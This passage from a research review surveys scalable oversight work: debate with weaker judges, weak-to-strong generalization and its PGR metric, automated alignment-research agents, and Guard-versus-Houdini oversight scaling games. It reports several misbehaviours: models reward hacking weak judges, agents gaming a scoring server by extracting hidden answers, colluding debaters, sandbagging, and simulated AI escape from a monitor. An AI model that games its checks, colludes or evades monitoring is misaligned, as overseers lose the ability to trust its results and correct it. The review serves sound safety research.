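An honest Alice can still lose if her argument is fragile. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, nearly a sixth of all the studies could be flawed without overturning the majority. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right is much more fragile, because a 1% doubt about each step could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. Bob can defeat such an argument by doubting every step a little, whether or not the argument is correct. The method therefore protects the judge from obfuscated arguments but also leads the judge to reject some sound ones, so it doesn't solve Barnes and Christiano's original problem of telling the two apart.

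### When weaker models judge

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models read a story and debate a question about it for a judge who couldn't see it. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. But these judges could have understood the story if they had seen it, so the debaters could help by quoting it. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the text was hidden, but judges who could see everything did not consistently do better with a debate than when they answered directly.

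*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges that could see everything but were less capable. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic, played by the same model, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer also argued its case without a critic. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that always agreed with the proposer would do badly.

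| Debater | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |

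The last two results are not statistically significant. The third row gives a range because judges were instructed in two different ways. Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals rarely changed a verdict.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the three successful pairings, judges who reached a correct verdict after a debate had done their own checking at least 91% of the time. The judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking 82% of the time without a critic but only 31% with one.

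Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. If both matter, a wider capability gap could help or hurt. A critic far more capable than the judge is more likely to notice errors the judge missed, but the judge is less likely to be able to check what the critic says.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the contest with collaboration. Two models with different answers try to identify the exact point on which they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time after this process and 49.2% of the time after a debate. The models started with two different answers, at least one of them right, so a judge could do about as well as the debate result by tossing a coin.

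The improvement was especially large for judges much weaker than the models. This makes sense because once the models agree, the judge usually accepts their answer, so its ability hardly matters. But the judge then depends on the models being reliable. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason well, an assumption that an overseer would want to test.

### People as judges

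Developers would like to replace human judges with AI models because people's time is expensive. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, using 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI models. The questions were about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

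Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. People who heard only one model argue for an assigned answer did not improve. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

The paper's title overstates the contrast. One of the two AI judges did improve, and both had much less room to improve than the people did. Even after the debate, people were not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and both AI judges were still right more often. But that lead mostly reflects what the AI judges already knew, so it may disappear on questions where the debaters know far more. The two models also started at nearly the same accuracy, then one improved and the other got worse, so a developer can't assume that a knowledgeable model will judge debates well.

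Groups of people did better than individuals. With weighted voting, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Adding more AI judges brought no significant improvement.

People also tend to trust a system they know is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was usually but not always correct. In the first of two studies, 192 people answered questions with help from GPT-4, which alone got 75% of them right. Half the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

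In the first study, a person who always agreed with GPT-4 would have been right 75% of the time, so a useful oversight method has to do better than that. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage will shrink as models learn more.

### Training against a weak judge

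A judge that is accurate on a fixed set of answers may become unreliable once developers use it for training, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as its judge. In these runs, they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

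Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues then added a critic that received more reward when the judge rejected an answer. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

The peak rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. Preventing the later decline matters more, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, so it was not very weak. When Kenton and colleagues weakened it, the model learned to fool it sooner, but an extra round in which the model answered the critic made up for much of the difference. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful in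 training than Elasky and colleagues found them to be in judging finished answers.

The critic can also learn to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critics soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left critics less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge during training unless developers restrict them.

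In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the weaker model the easier task of criticising the stronger model's answer without having to decide whether it was right. The stronger model then revised its answer. With a 14-billion-parameter model and a critic about a quarter of its size, the score on a test of following instructions rose from 61.6% to 72.1%, but the score on difficult science questions rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. In another pair, a critic that could solve 40% of a set of competition mathematics problems helped a stronger model improve from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems out of 60.

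Some of this gain may come just from getting a second try. Jin and colleagues didn't test whether the stronger model also improves when it revises without a critique. They did find that bad critiques help less than good ones and sometimes make the results slightly worse than having no critique.

They also trained the stronger model on the critiques, but kept only those that led to a correct answer. A developer would therefore need another way to check answers before using this method on problems nobody can solve. Weak critics can help a model that is trying to answer well, but they can't restrain a model with other aims, because the stronger model decides what to do with each critique.

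### If the debaters cooperate

Most of these experiments measured how well judges did when the debaters argued for different answers or had a reason to find each other's mistakes. They are poor evidence about debaters that work together against the judge. If Alice gives a false answer and Bob knowingly supports it, the judge has to evaluate the answer without help while two stronger models argue for it.

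Irving and colleagues recognised this danger in 2018. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but nobody can define honesty precisely enough in advance, so the two could collude by telling consistent lies. They therefore kept the rewards opposed. They also wanted evenly matched debaters, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute, and suggested using the same model for both sides. But two copies of a model may share blind spots and goals, which could make it easier for them to cooperate.

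In one test that resembles collusion, Kenton and colleagues told one player to give wrong answers and the other to convince a weakened judge that those answers were right. Training overrode these instructions, and the model's peak accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary debate, although the judge's verdicts were less reliable. They call this a relatively mild test and leave for future work the study of models that have learned to mislead. Opposed rewards can train a model to ignore an instruction, but they may not change a model that prioritizes some later goal over winning the debate.

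Before relying on debate as a safeguard against such models, a developer would need evidence that they compete with each other even on questions nobody can check. High accuracy on problems with known answers can't provide that evidence, because colluding debaters could argue honestly whenever they expected someone to check.

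## From 2023: training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Debate and criticism are meant to help a weak judge make fewer mistakes. Other researchers accept the mistakes and study whether a strong model trained on the weak judge's labels can still learn the right task.

Suppose a beginner marks a few hundred Italian sentences as correct or incorrect and gets a quarter of them wrong. A fluent speaker who sees the marked sentences without any explanation may work out that the beginner was checking grammar, and then mark new sentences far better than the beginner could. But a speaker who just tries to match the marks might also learn the beginner's mistakes.

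In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), first released in December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested which of these happens with AI models. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when a strong model, like the fluent speaker, performs better than the weaker model whose labels it was trained on.

### Supervisor, student and ceiling

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that had gone through only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing as pretraining the smallest. For each task, the experiment had three steps:

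1. Train a small model on examples with correct answers. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. Train a large model, the strong student, on those labels, without showing it any correct answers.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, which stands for what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

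The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from the supervisor to the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, gets 0, and one that does as well as the ceiling gets 1. A student that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score. PGR is hard to interpret when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 88 and the ceiling is 90, one extra point for the student raises PGR by 0.5.

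### Language, chess and chatbot replies

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by how much depended on the task.

For the language tasks, the researchers turned 22 datasets about ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects into choices between two answers. When a model at the level of GPT-2 (released in 2019) supervised GPT-4 on these tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. The chess task was to find the best first move in a puzzle. The third task, reward modelling, was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to real supervision, and it had the worst results.

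| Task | PGR with ordinary training | As the student grew |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Fell |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Stayed low |

Even if PGR stays constant, the student falls further below the ceiling as the ceiling rises. With a supervisor at 60, a ceiling of 90 and a PGR of 0.5, the student scores 75, which is 15 points below the ceiling. If a better model raises the ceiling to 98, the student scores 79, which is 19 points below. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human-level labels would not be enough to align superhuman models.

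The researchers also checked how far the students copied their supervisors' mistakes. When there are only two possible answers, a perfect student agrees with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. The real students agreed noticeably more often, so they had learned some of the errors, even before they had seen every training example once. Stopping the training at the best moment helped a good deal, but the researchers needed the correct answers to identify that moment. More encouragingly, larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, even though an arbitrary pattern of mistakes should be easier for a larger model to learn.

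### Trusting the student, or taking smaller steps

One remedy was to give more weight to what the student already believed. Burns and colleagues added a confidence term to the training, which rewards the student for being sure of its own answer even when the supervisor disagrees. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, explains that in its simplest form this amounts to averaging the supervisor's label with the student's own current verdict. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, the student currently favours "no", and the two have equal weight. The student now trains towards a probability of

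0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3

so the label has changed from a weak yes to a fairly clear no.

With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students and didn't help on some datasets, including ones where large models eventually do worse even with correct labels. We should expect this, because the term reinforces the student's predictions whether or not they are better than the supervisor's labels, and it helps only when they are.

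Bootstrapping was another remedy. The weakest model labels examples for a slightly stronger one, which labels examples for a stronger one still, and so on. On the chess puzzles, the researchers put two intermediate models between the supervisor and the largest student. With ordinary training, accuracy had levelled off as the gap between supervisor and student grew, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks in preliminary experiments, and not at all in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues suspect that small steps help only where PGR falls as the gap widens, which it did in chess but not in the other tasks. Each model in these chains learns from the one before, so the results are little evidence about chains of overseers whose opponents are trying to beat them.

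For reward modelling, the most useful remedy was to first train the student on the text of the ChatGPT conversations, good and bad together, without any ratings. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The training gave the student no information about which replies people liked, but made it more familiar with the kind of text it would have to judge.

### How a student can beat its teacher

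The usual explanation is that the student learns from the labels which of its existing skills to use, rather than learning a new one. Burns and colleagues found some direct evidence for this by training a simple classifier to read correct answers from a model's internal activity. Training the model on weak labels made those answers easier to find. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the untouched model, 78% on the model trained on weak labels, and 82% on a model fully trained on correct answers.

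Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved how large the improvement must be in a simplified setting. The models predict numbers, and their error is the average squared difference from the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels after training. The theorem is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

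So the student improves by at least the amount by which it fails to match its teacher.

For example, suppose two copies of a book are each worth £10. The teacher prices them from photographs at £9 and £13. The student identifies them as the same edition and always gives both the same price, so the closest it can get to the teacher's labels is £11 for each.

| Teacher's prices | Teacher's error | Student's prices | Misfit | Student's error |
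|---|---|---|---|---|
| £9 and £13 | 5 | £11 and £11 | 4 | 1 |
| £11 and £13 | 5 | £12 and £12 | 1 | 4 |
| £12 and £12 | 4 | £12 and £12 | 0 | 4 |

In the first row, the teacher's error is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5. The student can't reproduce the inconsistency between the two prices, so it copies only the part of the error that fits what it has already learned. In the last row, the teacher is consistently wrong, and the student copies the whole error.

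The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Each possible set of predictions is a point, and the error is squared distance. The student can reach only some of these points, and training takes it to the reachable point nearest the teacher. The lines from the student's point to the teacher and to the truth must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, the student could get closer to the teacher by moving slightly towards the truth, so it wouldn't be at the nearest point. The squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from student to teacher and from student to truth.

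This argument requires three conditions. First, the truth must be among the points the student can reach. Second, the reachable points must form a convex set, which means that the student can also reach any mixture of two sets of predictions it can reach. This holds if developers train only the last layer of a network, but generally not if they train all of it. Third, the student must find the nearest point, which in practice requires plenty of labels. Charikar and colleagues show that if the truth is slightly out of reach or the labels are limited, the theorem still holds with some extra error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other measures of error, including the one developers normally use when models choose between categories.

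The first condition matters most. Suppose one of the books really is a first edition worth £13 and the other is an ordinary copy worth £9, so the teacher's prices are exactly right. The student still prices both at £11, and its misfit is still 4, but now all of that is error the student has added. Charikar and colleagues saw the same reversal when they made the better model the teacher and the worse one the student. They also saw it when they gave both models very little data to learn from beforehand, because the larger network then learned a worse representation than the smaller one. Anyone can measure misfit without knowing the correct answers, but whether it reflects improvement or added error depends on whether the student really knows better than the teacher.

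In their experiments with simulated data, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. They also trained eight students to predict a property of molecules, each on labels from a different weak model, and tried using the theorem to choose the best student. They picked the one with the smallest difference between its teacher's error and the misfit, and it had the lowest true error, 1.07, compared with 1.12 to 1.24 for the others. All eight students had somewhat larger errors than the simplest form of the theorem allows, so its conditions held only approximately. Choosing a student this way also requires some correct answers, to measure the teacher's true error.

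A student may not even need more knowledge than its teacher to outperform it. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a linear model in which the teacher and student have the same capacity and train in the same way. The student can still outperform the teacher if it trains on an intermediate number of the teacher's labels. With too few labels it learns too little, and with too many it also learns the teacher's random errors, so collecting more weak labels to make up for their poor quality can make the student worse.

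### When the teaching fails

A student model can ignore random mistakes fairly easily, but systematic ones are harder to ignore, particularly when they come from a misleading pattern in the data. For example, photographs usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak model may rely partly on the background and mislabel a cow on sand.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied how much this matters. In their model, the outcome depends on the share of unusual photographs in the set that trained the teacher and in the set the teacher labels for the student. If the shares are equal and there are enough photographs, the student always improves on the teacher. The improvement tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the shares. If 40% of the teacher's photographs were unusual but only 10% of the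 student's are, the student may do worse than the teacher however many photographs it sees.

Tests on four image datasets agreed with this. When the teacher had learned from a skewed set, the student gained less as its own training photographs became more balanced, presumably because more of them were of the kind the teacher labeled badly. Liu and colleagues recovered some of the loss by retraining the student on only the examples it was most confident about, which improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Like the confidence term, this depends on the student's confidence being justified.

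A student also needs enough useful knowledge from pretraining to outperform its supervisor. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using 154 saved copies of one model and 317 of another, from successive stages of pretraining. They trained each copy on a smaller model's labels to predict which chatbot replies were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest copies, about the first 15 for one of the models, failed to beat their supervisor. Later copies did increasingly well until the improvement levelled off. How well a copy did depended closely on how easily a simple classifier could read the right answer from its internal activity before any training on weak labels. This predicted success better than the usual measure of progress in pretraining.

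This fits a theoretical result in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), in which weak labels bring out features that the strong model learned in pretraining, and the model keeps its knowledge of other tasks. Yao and colleagues accept that students can beat teachers without pretraining under special assumptions, as in Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear model. But for large language models, pretraining seems to be the main source of the student's advantage. If so, a weak supervisor can't use this method to train a strong model to do well at something it hasn't already partly learned.

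Choosing a supervisor is also hard, because equally accurate supervisors can produce students of different quality. In the first two rows of the book example, both teachers have an error of 5, but one leaves the student with an error of 1 and the other with an error of 4. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that this is a general problem. The result depends on which of the supervisor's errors the student absorbs, and accuracy doesn't measure that. In one of the paper's examples, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 leave the student with an error of 3. In another, equally accurate supervisors leave it with an error of 6, so it would have been better not to train it on their labels.

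Comparing the supervisors' labels doesn't solve this. If one supervisor's labels lead the student to price a book at £11 and another's lead it to £9, we can't tell from the labels which price is closer to the correct one. Li and Cai construct two situations that differ only in their correct answers, but a different supervisor is the better choice in each. Any method of judging whether the student has improved on a given supervisor will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Having some correct answers would settle the matter, and the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are, not on how complex the student is. Their proofs cover only students that learn in a linear way, and all their experiments use artificial data, so it isn't clear how often accuracy is misleading in practice.

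### A replication with open models

Outside researchers couldn't repeat the original experiment exactly, because OpenAI hadn't released the larger models. EleutherAI used two models that anyone can download, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B, which has about 16 times as many parameters, as the student. They tried 25 language datasets. On four, every model scored almost perfectly, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on the other 21.

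None of EleutherAI's attempts to improve on ordinary training helped consistently. They included training a fresh copy of the student on the student's own answers, changing how training penalised disagreement with the supervisor, and removing or replacing labels that looked doubtful. The confidence term came closest, beating ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets. If each method were equally likely to win on any dataset, the term would do that well only about 1.3% of the time. But the difference was not significant in tests that also accounted for its size on each dataset, so the term may have often helped by small amounts and sometimes hurt by larger ones.

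This doesn't contradict Burns and colleagues, who found that the term helps most when the gap between the weak and strong models is far wider than it was here. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything these students know about the tasks. It also notes that results varied so much between tasks and model sizes that anyone relying on the method would need trustworthy correct answers to check that it had worked.

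*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) notes that students have now beaten their teachers in reasoning as well, but that weak supervision still typically recovers only part of the gap. It argues that most methods are flawed because they train the student to match a target that comes from the teacher, so a student that matched it perfectly would be no better than the target. Its own method pushes the strong model in the direction that the weak model changed during training, without training it to match the weak model.

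### Nine agents and a scoring server

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that AI agents it had set to work on the problem had achieved a much higher score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The original experiment had done worst on a similar task.

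Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a best PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own sandbox, and all nine could post findings on a forum, exchange code and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. The agents chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and analysed the results. After five more days, or 800 agent-hours of work, they had reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

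The researchers had suggested a different, deliberately vague starting point to each agent. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. The agents also did worse when given a fixed procedure. When free to plan, they tended to run small tests of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

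The conditions favored the agents, so the gap between their 0.97 and the people's 0.23 overstates their advantage. The two people worked for a week, far less than the agents' 800 hours, and they were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the final test more like a practice test, and methods selected for their score on one test usually do somewhat worse elsewhere.

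The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on new tasks, adjusting their settings but not the methods themselves.

| Test | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences (where the agents developed them) | 0.97 | |
| Checking mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Checking computer code | 0.47 | Made matters worse |

The best method did very well on mathematics, and even on code it scored about twice as high as the human-tuned methods. The second method relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code than on mathematics.

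Anthropic then tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 was apparently never tested at this scale. Wen and colleagues suspect they did a poor job of drawing out the larger model's own opinions, which the method needs. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the data and models the agents worked with.

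Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem, for example by bypassing the weak teacher altogether or by getting information about the hidden answers out of the scoring system. None of the researchers had predicted this, and when they fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. It could do so because people could still understand what the agents had done, and it warns that they may not always be able to.

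The study is good evidence that agents can make fast progress on a problem when a computer can score every attempt. It is weaker evidence that weak supervision works, because the server used the correct answers to calculate each score, and the agents kept what scored well. This gave the agents indirect access to the answers, which a weak supervisor of a superhuman model would not have.

### What the score measures

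All three scores in the PGR formula depend on correct answers. Burns and colleagues say these answers would not exist in the situation they care about, where models do things that people can't evaluate. They tried to limit this problem in their own experiment by setting aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods, but they still needed correct answers to test whether the methods worked.

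They also list two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, models that learn from human writing become very good at predicting what people will say, so a superhuman student might be good at copying human answers, mistakes included, whereas the students in the experiment had never practised imitating small AI models. Second, the strong models had probably seen many questions like the test questions during pretraining, but a future model's pretraining data won't include examples of superhuman skills. To test the second concern, the researchers used an old image classifier to supervise a model that had learned from images without any labels. PGR was still between about 40% and 60%, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on having seen the answers.

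A more basic limitation is that none of the students had a reason to resist. PGR measures how much ability the labels draw out of a student that does whatever its training rewards. Suppose instead that a model could score 95 but holds back and scores 80 no matter how it is trained. With a supervisor at 60, the student and the ceiling both score 80, so PGR is a perfect 1 even though the model could score 15 points higher.

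*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) looked for signs of such behaviour in strong models trained on weak models' labels, mainly to make them harmless. It measured whether the strong models behaved worse on subjects that the weak models knew little about. By this measure, apparent deception increased with the capability gap. But weak models give more wrong labels on subjects they don't know, and even a perfectly cooperative strong model could learn bad behaviour from those labels. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two explanations.

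Even a true PGR of 1 would only bring the student up to its ceiling. If that ceiling is 90%, the student still gets one answer in ten wrong, and the training does nothing to block the effects of those errors. Supervisors without correct answers to hard questions could measure PGR on easier questions and assume it stays the same on hard ones, but in the chess puzzles PGR fell as the student got stronger.

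## 2025: measuring oversight against the size of the gap

The student models in weak-to-strong experiments had no reason to resist their supervisors. Engels and colleagues instead instructed strong models to get past weaker ones, and measured how the weaker side's success changed with the gap in ability. They wanted figures like those regulators use for other dangerous technologies. In the US, for example, a nuclear reactor must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. By the Elo formula, a guard that fails once in 10,000 attempts needs a rating 1,600 points above its opponent's.

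### Two roles, two ratings

Each game has a Guard, which does the overseeing, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. Fourteen language models played both roles. For each pairing, the researchers recorded the share of games the Guard won, which gave them a table with a row for every Guard and a column for every Houdini. A made-up table with two of each shows how such shares become ratings:

| | Houdini X | Houdini Y |
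|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 50% | 9% |
| Guard B | 91% | 50% |

Guard A and Houdini X are evenly matched, so we can give both a rating of 1,000. Houdini Y must then have 1,400, because Guard A beats it only about 1 time in 11. Guard B must also have 1,400, because it beats Houdini X about 10 times in 11. With these ratings, Guard B and Houdini Y should be evenly matched, and in the table they are. Real results never fit perfectly, so the researchers chose the ratings that fit best.

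A model can be much better in one role than in the other. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used a third rating, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and pick the better one. These ratings ranged from 1,103 for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, to 1,377 for a version of GPT-4o.

In their model of skill, which is flat, then rises, then is flat again, a rating in a game, E, depends on the general rating, g, in this way:

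E = L, if g is at most g₁

E = L + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂

E = U, if g is at least g₂

L and U are the two plateaus. Between them, each extra point of general ability adds α points in the game. If α is 2, a model with 100 more points of general ability is 200 points better at the game.

### Counting to 21

The researchers first tried this curve on a simple counting game. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by opening with only 1. Whenever the second player says k numbers, the first player says the next 5 − k, reaching 6, 11, 16 and then 21.

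The models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings followed the predicted curve, which is flat, then rises, then flattens again. Once a model had found the winning strategy, it could not improve further. The fit was less close among the weaker models. Engels and colleagues suggest that Arena ratings may partly measure which replies people like rather than how intelligent a model is.

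Among the best programs, those that moved first had higher ratings than those that moved second. A superintelligence that moved second would lose every game to a child who had memorised the numbers 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Ideally, an overseer would have a role like the first player's, in which modest ability is enough to beat any opponent.

### Four oversight games

The four oversight games have no known strategy of this kind.

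In Mafia, a party game, five villagers are the Guards and one secret mafioso is the Houdini. The mafioso eliminates a villager each night, and all surviving players vote to eliminate a suspect each day. The villagers win if they vote out the mafioso before it eliminates too many of them. General ability helped in both roles, but it helped the villagers more.

In Debate, the two debaters are Houdinis and the judge is the Guard. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Engels and colleagues had expected the second result because the debaters oppose each other. Presumably, extra skill helps the true side about as much as the false one. The researchers got similar results with two other sets of questions, but with a fourth, ability made little difference in either role.

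In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a working program so that it gives a wrong answer for one input the Houdini chooses. The program must still pass tests that the Houdini can't see. The Guard then inspects it five times and uses the majority verdict. The Houdini wins only if the alteration works and the Guard misses it. More capable Houdinis won more often, but only because more of their alterations worked. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working alteration if a more capable model had written it.

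Wargames is a role-playing game about a fictional AI company. One model, the Houdini, plays an AI that wants to escape, and another, the Guard, plays the system that monitors it. Each proposes five actions for every simulated month. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decides what happens and, after five months, whether the AI has escaped. More capable Guards did better, but more capable Houdinis did about as well as weaker ones, possibly because they all tried similar strategies.

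Engels and colleagues then estimated how often a Guard would succeed against a target 400 points above it in general ability. They let the Guard work through a chain of intermediate overseers when that improved its chances.

| Game | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Houdini's rating as general ability rises | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
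| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays roughly flat | 9.4% |

These percentages are hard to compare, because a Guard with no skill would win some games more often than others. A judge who tossed a coin would get 50% of debates right, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. A Guard that rejected every program would be no use in practice, but it would win Backdoor Code every time, because the Houdini's winning conditions don't penalise false alarms.

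### Who starts ahead, and who gains more

Oversight succeeds least often in Wargames, although extra ability hardly helps the Houdini there. Even weak Houdinis often escaped because the game strongly favoured them from the start. A game can favour one side when both players are equally able, and extra ability can also help one role more than the other. On a graph of game rating against general ability, the first effect is the difference in height between the two roles' lines, and the second is the difference in their slopes.

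Suppose a Guard is rated 300 points above an equally able Houdini, so that it wins 85% of the time. If it faces a Houdini with 400 more points of general ability, the result depends on how much those points raise the Houdini's rating.

| Houdini's gain per point of general ability | Guard's remaining lead | Guard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 64% |
| 1 | −100 | 36% |
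| 2 | −500 | 5% |

Engels and colleagues recommend looking for oversight games in which Guards start ahead and also gain more from ability than Houdinis do. However, the Guard's larger gain helps only if the Guard itself improves. A human overseer's abilities stay about the same while AI gets better, so for people the Houdini's gain from ability matters most, and the gap becomes irrelevant only if the Houdini gains nothing.

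In Backdoor Code, the Guards start ahead but the Houdinis gain more as models improve, so a future model might be better at hiding flaws than at finding them. That forecast may be too pessimistic for this game. The Houdinis improved by making fewer mistakes of their own, and a model that already makes none can't improve any further that way. Their scores should therefore level off unless models also get better at deceiving the Guard. On the other hand, the hidden flaws were simple and would often have been obvious to a person, whereas flaws in real software can be spread across many files.

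### A chain of overseers

Nested oversight divides a large gap into smaller ones, as Burns and colleagues did in training. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model.

Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each step. Engels and colleagues work this out for the case in which one point of general ability brings one point in the game for both roles. Let D be the total gap in general ability and n the number of equal steps. Let a be the Guard's advantage over an equally able Houdini. At each step the Houdini is D/n points stronger in general, so it leads by D/n − a points in the game, and the chain succeeds with probability

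p = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))]^n

With a gap of 400 points and no advantage for either side, a single step succeeds 9.1% of the time. If the chain has two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 5.8% of the time. If the Guard has an advantage of 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, the Guard leads by 200 points in each and wins each 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds about 58% of the time.

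| Guard's advantage at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
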